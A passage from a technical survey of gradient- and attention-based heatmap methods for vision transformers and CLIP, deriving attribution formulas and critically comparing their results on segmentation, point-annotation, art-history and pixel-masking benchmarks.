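$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_j} = \sum_k g_k\,a_k(\delta_{jk}-a_j) = a_j\,(g_j - s) = (-0.096,\ 0.153,\ -0.066,\ 0.010).$$

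The four numbers add up to zero, because attention can only move between patches. Agarwal and colleagues apply the formula to the loss and interpret it to mean that a training step moves attention towards patches whose values are better than average. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the same formula to pass credit back to the queries and keys.

The formula also gives the effect of blocking the class token from attending to patch $j$. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the score drops by $a_j(g_j-s)/(1-a_j)$. This matches the estimate that WISH uses to select heads, and it is exact here because the readout is linear. Blocking patch 1 raises the score from 0.237 to 0.557, although the patch contributed 0.07. Both numbers are correct, because the contribution measures patch 1 against nothing, while the blocking test measures it against the other three patches.

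| Quantity | Question it answers | Patches, highest value first |
|---|---|---|
| $a_j$ | Where did the class token look? | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| $g_j$ | Where would extra attention raise the score most, with the other weights fixed? | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| $a_jg_j$ | How much did each patch add to the score? | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| $a_j(g_j-s)$ | Which query-key product would raise the score most if it grew slightly? | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
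| $a_j(g_j-s)/(1-a_j)$ | How far would the score fall if the class token could not attend to the patch? | 2, 4, 3, 1 |

AttentionCAM and Grad-ECLIP are not in the table because their values can't be interpreted this simply. AttentionCAM gives all patches credit at the same average rate, and Grad-ECLIP multiplies the gradient by a weight that the model never applied.

The gradient before the softmax has its own weakness, because it can be zero at positions that the output depends on. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions, whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Blocking either of the first two positions changes nothing, because the other takes over its weight, so both have a gradient of zero before the softmax.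 Blocking both lowers the output to 0. The gradient with respect to the attention weight is 1 for each of them, and CheferCAM's product of attention and gradient is 0.5.

The same can happen in an image when a large object covers many similar patches that share nearly all the attention. A map based on the gradient before the softmax would then be almost blank on the object. Edin and colleagues reduce the problem by flattening the softmax during the backward pass, so positions with different values enter the comparison. They tested this on language models, not image encoders.

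### Several heads, MLP blocks and many layers

With several heads, AttentionCAM multiplies each head by its own average gradient, so its ranking can differ from raw attention even if all those averages are positive. CheferCAM and LeGrad no longer reliably give zero heat to patches that lower the score. Suppose a second head gives patch 3 a weight of 0.10 and a gradient of 0.3, for a product of 0.03. Over both heads, the patch lowers the score by 0.015. CheferCAM sets the first head's negative product to zero before averaging, so it gives the patch a heat of 0.015. LeGrad does the same with the gradients alone and gives it 0.15.

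MLP blocks and normalisation make the readout nonlinear, so gradients can saturate. If the score levelled off at 0.2, for example, every gradient would be zero, because $w\cdot o$ is already 0.237. CheferCAM, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP would then produce blank maps.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) handles this case by averaging the gradient as all the attention weights grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplying that average by the weights. The score rises for the first 84 per cent of that path, so the result is 0.84 times the original contributions, or (0.059, 0.169, −0.038, 0.010), which adds up to 0.2. The method needs a separate backward pass for each point on the path.

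The path starts from a state the network can never reach, because real attention weights don't add up to zero. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) also questions whether such a starting point is neutral. Other heads and the skip connections remain active in a standard transformer, so switching off one attention map doesn't remove the evidence.

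A full network also has many more terms than the example's four. TextSpan's sum over layers, heads and tokens has 28,368 attention terms in the base model. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that this sum doesn't apply directly to transformers that use other forms of attention, such as attention within local windows.

Earlier layers also mix information between patches before the last layer. Suppose 0.4 of patch 2's gradient of 1.0 comes from information that an earlier layer copied from patch 4. Then 0.08 of patch 2's contribution comes from patch 4's part of the image. Counting it there raises patch 4's total from 0.012 to 0.092, which is higher than patch 1's. CheferCAM is designed to track such transfers by multiplying across layers, but LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP do not trace them.

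## Segmentation benchmarks, procedure and results

Segmentation tests compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Almost every paper that introduces one of these methods includes such a test, and the new method usually scores highest. The tests measure localisation, not faithfulness, as Zhao and colleagues point out about their own results.

Each test image has a known class. The researchers compute a heatmap for the logit of that class if the model is a classifier, or for the similarity to a prompt such as "A photo of a dog" if it is CLIP. They enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image, label every pixel above a threshold as object and the rest as background, and compare the result with the drawn mask. Because the heatmap method is given the correct class, images the model would have misclassified count the same as the others.

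### What the scores measure

Let $P$ be the set of pixels that the thresholded heatmap labels as object, and $G$ the set inside the drawn mask. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that have the right label. Intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two sets don't touch. Mean IoU, or mIoU, averages this value, but papers differ in what they average over. Some count only the object, while others also compute the IoU of the background and take the mean of the two. In Lightning AI's *Mean Intersection over Union (mIoU)*, the documentation of a software library for such scores, counting the background is a setting that is on by default.

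Average precision needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the pixels, ranked from hottest to coldest. Each object pixel has a share, which is the fraction of pixels from the top of the ranking down to and including that pixel that belong to the object. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the object pixels hold ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5, the shares are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8, and the average precision is 0.89.

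The pointing game looks at a single pixel. An image counts as a hit if the hottest pixel lies on the object, and the score is the share of hits. Its energy version measures how much of the total heat falls inside the mask:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{p\in G} M_p}{\sum_{p} M_p}.$$

A uniform heatmap has an energy score equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers. Adding the same positive constant to every pixel moves the energy score towards that fraction, but doesn't change the average precision, which depends only on the ranking of the pixels.

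### How the threshold decides the score

For example, an image might have 16 patches, four of which belong to the object. In the sparse map, the object patches have values of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the background patches are all 0. In the broad map, all four object patches are 1, five background patches around them are 0.45, and the other seven are 0. Both maps rank every object patch above every background patch.

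| | Sparse map | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Energy inside the object | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Object IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Object IoU, threshold at the map's mean | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Either map can score higher, depending on the threshold. In the sparse map, a fixed threshold of 0.5 selects only one of the object's four patches, while a threshold at the map's mean, 0.12, selects all four. In the broad map, a threshold of 0.5 excludes the five warm background patches, but the mean, 0.39, includes them.

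Chefer and colleagues thresholded each map at its own mean, at least for pixel accuracy and presumably for mIoU. Bousselham and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and give a threshold of 0.5. In CheferCAM's maps on CLIP, a few tokens hold most of the heat, as in the sparse map in the example, so the fixed threshold puts the method at a disadvantage.

Including the background in mIoU can also hide a failure. At a threshold of 0.5, the sparse map's background IoU is 0.80, so averaging over object and background raises its score from 0.25 to 0.53. Even a mask that labels every pixel as background gets a pixel accuracy of 75 per cent and a two-way mIoU of 37.5 per cent. Chefer and colleagues do not say in their description of the test whether mIoU includes the background, and later papers adopted their protocol. An mIoU near 40 per cent on their benchmark could therefore mean moderate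 overlap with the object or almost none.

### Three datasets

ImageNet-Segmentation, which Chefer and colleagues introduced to this field, has 4,276 images from 445 ImageNet categories. ImageNet-S is a different, larger dataset. Zhao and colleagues used its validation set, which has 12,419 images from 919 categories. The table in the LeGrad paper is labelled ImageNet-S, but the image count it reports matches the older ImageNet-Segmentation. Both datasets take their images from ImageNet, which was built around one main class per photograph.

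OpenImagesV7 covers far more kinds of object, with 5,827 labels across the 36,702 images in its validation set. It marks objects with points instead of outlines. Bousselham and colleagues generated heatmaps only for classes present in the image, so the test does not measure the heat a map shows for an absent object.

### Results on ImageNet-Segmentation

The table combines the 2020 results of Chefer and colleagues with those in the LeGrad paper. The 2020 test used a base vision transformer trained as an ImageNet classifier. The LeGrad test used the ViT-B/16 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained on the LAION-2B collection of image-text pairs. The stated thresholds are the mean for the classifier and 0.5 for OpenCLIP. All scores are percentages.

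| Method | Classifier: pixel accuracy | Classifier: mIoU | Classifier: average precision | OpenCLIP: pixel accuracy | OpenCLIP: mIoU | OpenCLIP: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 51.09 | 32.89 | 55.68 | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 57.94 | 84.67 | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 55.42 | 84.76 | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 46.37 | 80.24 | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
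| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 40.82 | 71.60 | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Transformer Attribution | 79.70 | 61.95 | 86.03 | – | – | – |
| CheferCAM | – | – | – | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| LeGrad | – | – | – | 77.52 | 58.66 | 82.49 |
| TextSpan | – | – | – | 73.01 | 40.26 | 81.4 |

On the classifier, Transformer Attribution leads on all three scores, but rollout, which does not distinguish between classes, is only 1.3 points behind in average precision. On OpenCLIP, rollout's average precision drops by 10 points and falls below that of raw attention. Average precision does not depend on a threshold, so a different cut-off can't explain the drop. The two models' attention maps must differ in how well they follow the object, so a ranking of methods on a supervised classifier may not hold for CLIP.

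In the OpenCLIP results, all the rows from LRP to CheferCAM exactly match a table that Gandelsman and colleagues published half a year before LeGrad. Bousselham and colleagues either copied the rows or got identical values by running the same code on the same model. Gandelsman and colleagues cite the Transformer Attribution paper for the score of 47.47, so the row labelled "CheferCAM" may show that older relevance method.

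It is also unclear which method the Grad-CAM row shows. Gandelsman and colleagues refer to Chefer and colleagues for details of the methods they compared, so the row may show the version that weights attention heads rather than the token version in the LeGrad supplement. Grad-CAM baselines are unreliable in the wider literature too, because papers use the name for different methods. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of this usage, describes one segmentation system whose "Grad-CAM-style" step refines attention maps without averaging any gradients, and another that works on feature maps from CLIP's image encoder.

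### How much of LeGrad's lead depends on the threshold

By mIoU, LeGrad is far ahead of every other method on OpenCLIP. By average precision, its lead over some of them is much smaller:

| LeGrad's lead over | mIoU (points) | Average precision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| CheferCAM | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| TextSpan | 18.4 | 1.1 |

LeGrad ranks pixels clearly better than Grad-CAM, so its lead does not depend on the threshold. TextSpan ranks them almost as well as LeGrad, but its mIoU is the second-lowest of the eight methods tested on OpenCLIP, above only LRP's. Its pixel accuracy of 73 per cent is higher than CheferCAM's even though its mIoU is lower. A method can have high pixel accuracy and low mIoU when few pixels pass the threshold, because most of the image is correctly labelled as background but the object is missed.

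Gandelsman and colleagues had measured much better results for TextSpan themselves, with a pixel accuracy of 75.21, an mIoU of 54.50 and an average precision of 81.61. With these figures, LeGrad's lead in mIoU falls from 18.4 points to 4.2.

The two TextSpan results differ by 14 points in mIoU but by only 0.2 in average precision, so the maps must rank the pixels almost equally well. The most likely reason for the mIoU gap is a different threshold. Bousselham and colleagues may instead have skipped the original method's step of subtracting the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, but that would probably have changed the ranking more, since the average differs from pixel to pixel.

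If the other baseline scores came from the earlier table along with its threshold, LeGrad and TextSpan were the only methods in the table thresholded at 0.5. The comparison between LeGrad and CheferCAM would then mix two procedures, and nobody could tell from the mIoU alone whether the difference in thresholds helped or hurt LeGrad. LeGrad's 4.2-point lead in average precision is safer evidence.

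For someone who wants to see a whole dog, a broad map that covers it is more useful than one with a single bright spot on its ear. But most display software lets the user choose the colour scale, which amounts to choosing a threshold, and a map with good average precision becomes useful once the user adjusts the scale to suit it.

### Point annotations on OpenImagesV7

The largest differences in the LeGrad paper come from OpenImagesV7, where the score is p-mIoU. The paper gives no formula. The natural one counts annotated points instead of pixels:

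$$\text{p-IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of object points that the thresholded map covers, $FP$ the number of background points it covers and $FN$ the number of object points it misses. Averaging over classes gives p-mIoU. Suppose six points lie on an object and four lie on the background. A map that covers three object points and one background point scores 3 / (3 + 1 + 3) = 0.43.

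Bousselham and colleagues ran the test at a threshold of 0.5 on three sizes of OpenCLIP and on SigLIP, with these results in per cent:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | SigLIP-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 | 0.07 |
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 | 6.97 |
| AttentionCAM | 5.87 | 4.74 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| CheferCAM | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 | 1.94 |
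| TextSpan | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 | – |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 | 25.40 |

AttentionCAM and CheferCAM both score 5.87 on ViT-B/16, although their formulas differ and their scores on the other three encoders are far apart. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error is at least as likely, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

The low scores are also strange when compared with simple baselines. If a share $r$ of the points lie on the object, a mask that covers the whole image scores $r$ under the formula above. A mask that covers a random half of the image scores $r/(1+r)$, because it catches half the object points and half the background points. When $r$ is one half, these baselines are 50 and about 33 per cent. Raw attention's 0.94 per cent is far below both unless object points are extremely rare. A map that consistently highlights the wrong place could score that low,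 but a simpler explanation is that hardly any pixels pass the 0.5 threshold.

The same calculation makes LeGrad's score of 48 hard to judge. Its advantage over a mask of the whole image depends on the share of object points, which the paper doesn't report, and the table doesn't include a full mask as a baseline. LeGrad's maps certainly don't cover the whole image, since a full mask could reach a pixel accuracy of 77.5 per cent on ImageNet-Segmentation only if the objects filled three quarters of the frame. But LeGrad's fivefold lead over TextSpan on the point test is probably due in large part to the fixed threshold, because the two methods rank pixels about equally well on ImageNet-Segmentation.

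OpenImagesV7 is also a harder set, with thousands of labels, whereas ImageNet images have a single main object. LeGrad may really be better at the rarer labels. Computing average precision over the annotated points, or testing each method at its own best threshold, would show whether it is.

### SigLIP and sound prompts

On SigLIP, LeGrad's score of 25.40 is more than three times Grad-CAM's. Raw attention, rollout and AttentionCAM score below 0.2 per cent. CheferCAM scores only 1.94, but it beats Grad-CAM in every masking test on the same encoder, so its patch ranking must contain useful information that this localisation score does not capture.

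In the SigLIP maps, the same background regions lit up for every prompt. To remove this false heat, Bousselham and colleagues made a map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set the heat in the other maps to zero wherever the "a photo of" map exceeded 0.8. They don't say whether the published scores of every method include this correction. It can also erase an object that is hot in the "a photo of" map.

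Bousselham and colleagues also tested sound prompts instead of text. They used ImageBind, a model that places images, audio and other kinds of data in one shared space, to find the part of a picture that matched a recording. The test images came with masks of the objects making the sound or named in the speech.

| Model | Sound: average precision | Sound: mIoU | Speech: average precision | Speech: mIoU |
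|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVENet | 16.8 | 17.0 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| CAVMAE | 26.0 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 19.9 |
| DenseAV | 32.7 | 24.2 | 48.7 | 36.8 |
| ImageBind | 18.3 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ImageBind with LeGrad | 48.0 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 21.8 |

For sounds, LeGrad raised ImageBind's average precision by almost 30 points, a gain that the choice of threshold can't explain. This is the paper's best evidence that LeGrad can find the right region where a simpler readout of the same model does not. For speech, the gain was only three points. ImageBind was not trained on speech, and a heatmap can't locate what a word refers to if the model doesn't recognise the word.

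DenseAV and the other two systems in the table are separate models, so their scores can't be used to compare heatmap methods. The experiment didn't test CheferCAM or Grad-CAM on ImageBind, so although the result favors LeGrad over ImageBind's own baseline, other gradient methods might have done as well.

### Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet-S

Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with five scores. Their table did not include LeGrad. All values run from 0 to 1.

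| Method | Pointing game | Energy | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.288 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.252 | 0.335 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
| CheferCAM | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.477 | 0.407 | 0.089 |
| M2IB | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.147 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.718 | 0.456 | 0.248 |
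| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.755 | 0.461 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda$ | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.737 | 0.516 | 0.331 |

Grad-ECLIP's hottest pixel is on the object in 89 per cent of images, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP Surgery. Grad-ECLIP also has the best average precision by a wide margin. CLIP Surgery scores higher on pixel accuracy and mask overlap. Zhao and colleagues explain that these two measures favour maps with high values across the whole object, such as CLIP Surgery's.

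Grad-ECLIP shows the same trade-off. Removing its spatial weight $\lambda$, the rescaled query-key similarity, makes the map broader and raises mask overlap from 0.287 to 0.331, but lowers average precision and energy. Whether the spatial weight appears to help therefore depends on the metric.

The pixel accuracy in this table probably counts only the pixels inside the mask. Raw attention scores 0.028, which can't be ordinary pixel accuracy, because a sparse map labels most of the image as background and should get most background pixels right. If only pixels inside the mask count, a map that marks the entire image would score perfectly, so CLIP Surgery's five-point lead is little evidence that its heatmap stays inside the mask.

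*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares heatmap methods across convolutional networks and transformers, provides a baseline for the energy scores. On 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, the masks covered 18 per cent of the frame on average, so a random map scores 0.18. The average for the full set may be slightly different, but raw attention (0.132) and MaskCLIP (0.141) do no better than chance by this measure. Yet MaskCLIP has a higher average precision than CheferCAM. A similarity map with high values everywhere would explain most of this discrepancy, because the constant part lowers the energy score without changing the order of the pixels.

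The pointing game, by contrast, is too easy on this dataset. Nishankar and colleagues note that ImageNet-S objects are large and centred, so any method whose maps peak near the middle scores close to the maximum. *Does Explainability Transfer?* also attributes the saturation to the score rather than to any method. That paper counts a hit anywhere in the object's bounding box, which is even easier than hitting the mask. In Zhao and colleagues' table the scores range from 0.12 to 0.89, so the test does separate methods on CLIP, but the table doesn't include the score of a fixed point at the centre. Grad-ECLIP's advantage in average precision is therefore more informative than its pointing-game score of 0.89.

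These values cannot be compared with the ImageNet-Segmentation results. CheferCAM has an average precision of 0.41 in this table and 78 per cent in the LeGrad paper. Different images and CLIP weights could explain part of that gap, as could the possible confusion with Transformer Attribution, but a nearly twofold difference suggests that the papers also calculate average precision differently.

### A comparison on paintings

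Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods and proposed no new one. Art historians already use CLIP to search image collections, and Schneider wanted to know whether heatmaps make its matches understandable. The comparison included Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant meant for images with several objects of the same class), LayerCAM, LeGrad, ScoreCAM, gScoreCAM and CLIP Surgery, but not CheferCAM or Grad-ECLIP.

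None of the models was fine-tuned on art. The test images came from two collections with boxes drawn around religious figures, their attributes and other motifs. IconArt has 1,480 test images with 4,931 boxes across 10 classes, and 1,037 of the images contain at least one class. ArtDL has 4,166 test images with 3,793 boxes across 59 classes, and 808 of the images contain at least one class.

Schneider drew the tightest box around each heatmap's largest connected region above a threshold. The box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box reached 0.3, or 0.5 in a stricter version. Because results are very sensitive to the threshold, Schneider tried values from 0.2 to 0.9 and reported the best score for each method. This removes most of the disadvantage that sparse maps have at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The figures are the percentage of correct boxes.

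| Method | IconArt, IoU 0.3 | IconArt, IoU 0.5 | ArtDL, IoU 0.3 | ArtDL, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8 | 14.8 | 52.3 | 30.2 |
| LeGrad | 27.2 | 13.7 | 43.8 | 25.5 |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1 | 10.4 | 35.6 | 16.7 |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4 | 11.2 | 38.2 | 17.3 |
| LayerCAM | 17.8 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 8.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8 | 5.8 | 24.2 | 11.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9 | 3.6 | 26.8 | 7.0 |

CLIP Surgery came first in every column and LeGrad second. They were less than two points apart on IconArt, but 8.5 points apart on ArtDL at the looser criterion. At that criterion, LeGrad found about twice as many objects as Grad-CAM on IconArt and 1.6 times as many on ArtDL. At the stricter criterion, it found nearly four times as many on both.

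These ratios depend on the encoder as well as the method. Schneider ran LeGrad on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and the other six methods on ResNet-50×16, a large convolutional version of CLIP. The table therefore can't show whether LeGrad beats Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, or whether CLIP Surgery would still lead if it and LeGrad used the same encoder.

Object size mattered more than the choice between the best methods. Schneider counted objects as small if they covered less than 1 per cent of the image. At an IoU of 0.3, the percentages of correct boxes were:

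| Method | IconArt: small | IconArt: medium | IconArt: large | ArtDL: small | ArtDL: medium | ArtDL: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 8.6 | 24.5 | 66.2 | 20.7 | 49.5 | 74.9 |
| LeGrad | 8.5 | 25.9 | 64.4 | 17.8 | 42.8 | 70.4 |
| ScoreCAM | 4.3 | 22.6 | 62.3 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 64.6 |
| gScoreCAM | 6.8 | 23.6 | 60.2 | 8.9 | 36.8 | 66.3 |
| LayerCAM | 4.2 | 17.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
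| Grad-CAM++ | 2.8 | 8.8 | 44.3 | 4.0 | 14.9 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 21.5 | 25.1 | 10.6 | 38.5 | 27.9 |

Small objects make up 46 per cent of the boxes in IconArt and 19 per cent in ArtDL, which Schneider gives as one reason for the lower scores on IconArt. ViT-B/32 is badly suited to small objects because its patches are too large. At CLIP's usual input size of 224 pixels, it divides the image into 7 by 7 patches, so each patch covers 2 per cent of the image, more than twice the area of any small object.

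Unusually, Grad-CAM finds a larger share of the medium objects on ArtDL (38.5 per cent) than of the large ones (27.9 per cent). On medium objects it does better than LayerCAM, ScoreCAM or gScoreCAM. Its hot regions are probably too compact to fill a large box, even at the lowest threshold tried. The overall score does not show this weakness, which might not matter to a reader who only needs to know roughly where an object is.

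The best method also changed with the class. For "baby Jesus", LeGrad was right in 76.8 per cent of cases and CLIP Surgery in 48.2. For large figures of Mary in IconArt, CLIP Surgery was right in 85.8 per cent of cases and LeGrad in 76.6, and for nudity the rates were 66.2 and 50.3. Over half of ArtDL's classes have fewer than 50 examples, so differences for single classes can be due to chance.

The absolute scores depend partly on the procedure. Each heatmap yields only one box, but a painting may contain many angels, so a heatmap that correctly highlights all of them can still miss most of the annotated boxes. If the highlighted regions merge, the single box around them may not match any annotated box.

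Schneider then asked 33 students at two German universities to judge the same methods. They saw seven artworks, each with two target concepts, such as the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*. For each concept, they marked the relevant area with the mouse and then ranked the seven heatmaps by how well they matched it. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM had the best average ranks, with gScoreCAM close behind. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked lowest, as in the box test.

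Agreement between participants depended on the concept. Schneider measured it with Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). $W$ was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, 0.71 for the snake and 0.62 for a left foot in a painting by Ingres, but low for "lustful" and for the Sphinx. Participants with basic knowledge of art history preferred CLIP Surgery, and those with more knowledge slightly preferred LeGrad, though the difference was not statistically significant.

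The study is small, and more than a third of the participants did not rank every map, so Schneider estimated the missing ranks statistically. The participants also judged each map against the area they had just marked, which makes their rankings a second localisation test. The agreement between the rankings and the box test therefore gives no further evidence about which regions CLIP used.

### Other tests that include LeGrad

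*DAVE* (2026), which introduces a competing method, provides an outside measurement of LeGrad on ordinary ImageNet models. In the energy pointing game, LeGrad placed between 77.5 and 82.3 per cent of its heat on the object across four models. These scores are far above the energy scores in Zhao and colleagues' table, but the two sets come from different networks and probably use different annotations. ImageNet's standard annotations are boxes, which include more of the image than outlines do.

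*DAVE* also used the grid pointing game, which arranges images of different classes in a grid and measures the share of the heat for each class that falls in that class's cell. LeGrad scored between 29.0 and 47.7 per cent on the same four models. In a two-by-two grid, for example, an evenly spread heatmap would score 25 per cent.

On those four models, more than half of LeGrad's heat fell on images of other classes when the grid contained several classes. The single-object benchmarks cannot detect this fault, because they count heat on the only prominent object as correct whichever class produced it. The grid is an artificial image unlike anything in the models' training, which may lower the scores, but it is the only one of these localisation tests that directly penalises a map for highlighting the wrong object.

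The choice of network can also change how methods rank. Nishankar and colleagues ran 14 earlier methods on ten architectures and found that each failed on at least one family of networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports that rankings flipped between architectures, especially on transformers that replace ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less computation. Most papers on CheferCAM and LeGrad used a plain vision transformer, so their results may not hold for the window-based and hybrid designs that the two comparisons above also cover.

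## Masking tests and a user study

On ImageNet-S, CLIP Surgery's heatmaps overlapped the objects better than Grad-ECLIP's. But when Zhao and colleagues deleted pixels in order, starting with the hottest, CLIP's accuracy fell more with Grad-ECLIP's ranking than with CLIP Surgery's. A heatmap can cover the whole object even when the model used only part of it or relied on the surroundings. Masking tests therefore measure how masking pixels affects the model, without comparing the heatmap to the object's outline.

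### Removing pixels in heatmap order

A masking test ranks the pixels by heat, covers a growing share of them with a plain colour or noise, and records how often the model still picks the right class. Positive masking covers the hottest pixels first, and negative masking covers the coldest first. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly under positive masking and slowly under negative masking.

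Deletion is another name for positive masking. Insertion is negative masking in reverse, because removing the lowest-scoring 90 per cent of an image's pixels gives the same result as starting with a blank image and restoring the highest-scoring 10 per cent.

The score is the area under the accuracy curve (AUC), which is the average accuracy over the $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Acc}_n.$$

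If accuracy is 60, 40, 20 and 10 per cent during deletion, the area under the curve is 32.5. If accuracy is 10, 30, 50 and 60 per cent during insertion, the area is 37.5. Insertion minus deletion is then 5 points.

Bousselham and colleagues mask up to 90 per cent of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, once starting with the highest-ranked pixels and once with the lowest. Zhao and colleagues change 0.5 per cent of the pixels at a time and stop after 100 steps, at half the image. A random ranking should score about the same in both of Bousselham and colleagues' tests, but it should get a negative difference in Zhao and colleagues' version because that version stops halfway. Both procedures use only the order of the pixels, so neither requires choosing a threshold, which complicates segmentation scores.

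### LeGrad, TextSpan and CheferCAM on OpenCLIP

The table gives Bousselham and colleagues' results for heatmaps of the true class. The last four columns show the negative score minus the positive score, so a useless ranking gets about zero.

| Method | B/16, negative (higher is better) | B/16, positive (lower is better) | B/16, difference | L/14, difference | H/14, difference | BigG/14, difference |
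|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 52.27 | 13.97 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| TextSpan | 52.81 | 14.26 | 38.6 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
| CheferCAM | 49.28 | 17.70 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Raw attention | 46.97 | 20.23 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 45.26 | 22.86 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 4.6 | −15.3 |
| Rollout | 44.36 | 23.03 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 16.5 | −10.3 |
| AttentionCAM | 39.68 | 34.12 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 15.1 | 15.5 |

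The gaps between methods are far smaller in the masking tests, where LeGrad and TextSpan are level, than on OpenImagesV7, where LeGrad's overlap score on ViT-B/16 was five times TextSpan's and eight times CheferCAM's. Raw attention scored below 1 per cent on OpenImagesV7, but in the masking tests it ranks pixels better than Grad-CAM does. Its map therefore contains usable information, which supports the view that the fixed threshold caused much of the gap on OpenImagesV7.

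In Bousselham and colleagues' scores for the true class, LeGrad beats TextSpan in positive masking on all four encoders, and TextSpan beats LeGrad in negative masking on three of them. They write nearly the reverse, that LeGrad is comparable to TextSpan in positive masking and slightly better in negative masking. CheferCAM is about five points ahead of raw attention on three of the encoders and 6.6 points ahead on ViT-L/14, so weighting attention by its gradient gives a consistent but modest gain.

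On ViT-BigG/14, the largest encoder, Grad-CAM and rollout do worse than a random ranking. Removing the pixels they mark as important lowers accuracy less than removing the others. Grad-CAM's result could come from using an unsuitable layer, since the best layer differs between encoders.

Grad-CAM's results for the predicted and true classes on ViT-B/16 are hard to reconcile. With maps for the predicted class, it scores 32.01 and 36.52, about 13 points worse in each test than with maps for the true class. The two maps are identical whenever the model is right, which is the case for about 70 per cent of the images, so scores on the other 30 per cent would have to differ by some 44 points on average to produce that gap. LeGrad's scores for the predicted and true classes differ by about two points or less. The two sets of Grad-CAM results probably come from different layers or settings, and the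 13-point difference between them is larger than the gap between Grad-CAM and LeGrad in the table.

The top methods rank similarly on other models. On SigLIP, LeGrad scored 51.67 and 17.55, and CheferCAM scored 49.13 and 21.15. AttentionCAM scored 45.71 and 44.92, almost what a random ranking would get. On a vision transformer trained as an ImageNet classifier, LeGrad scored 56.43 and 14.13, and CheferCAM scored 55.70 and 16.75.

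### Grad-ECLIP on class names and captions

Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on the ImageNet validation set and on COCO captions. For ImageNet, the table gives top-1 accuracy with heatmaps for the true class. The last column is for the task of choosing the right caption for an image. Two caption columns in the published table are in the wrong order, so the values here come from that table's separate insertion and deletion scores.

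| Method | ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet, insertion minus deletion | COCO captions, insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.051 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.061 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
| CheferCAM | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | 0.000 |
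| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.101 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | −0.052 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | −0.038 |

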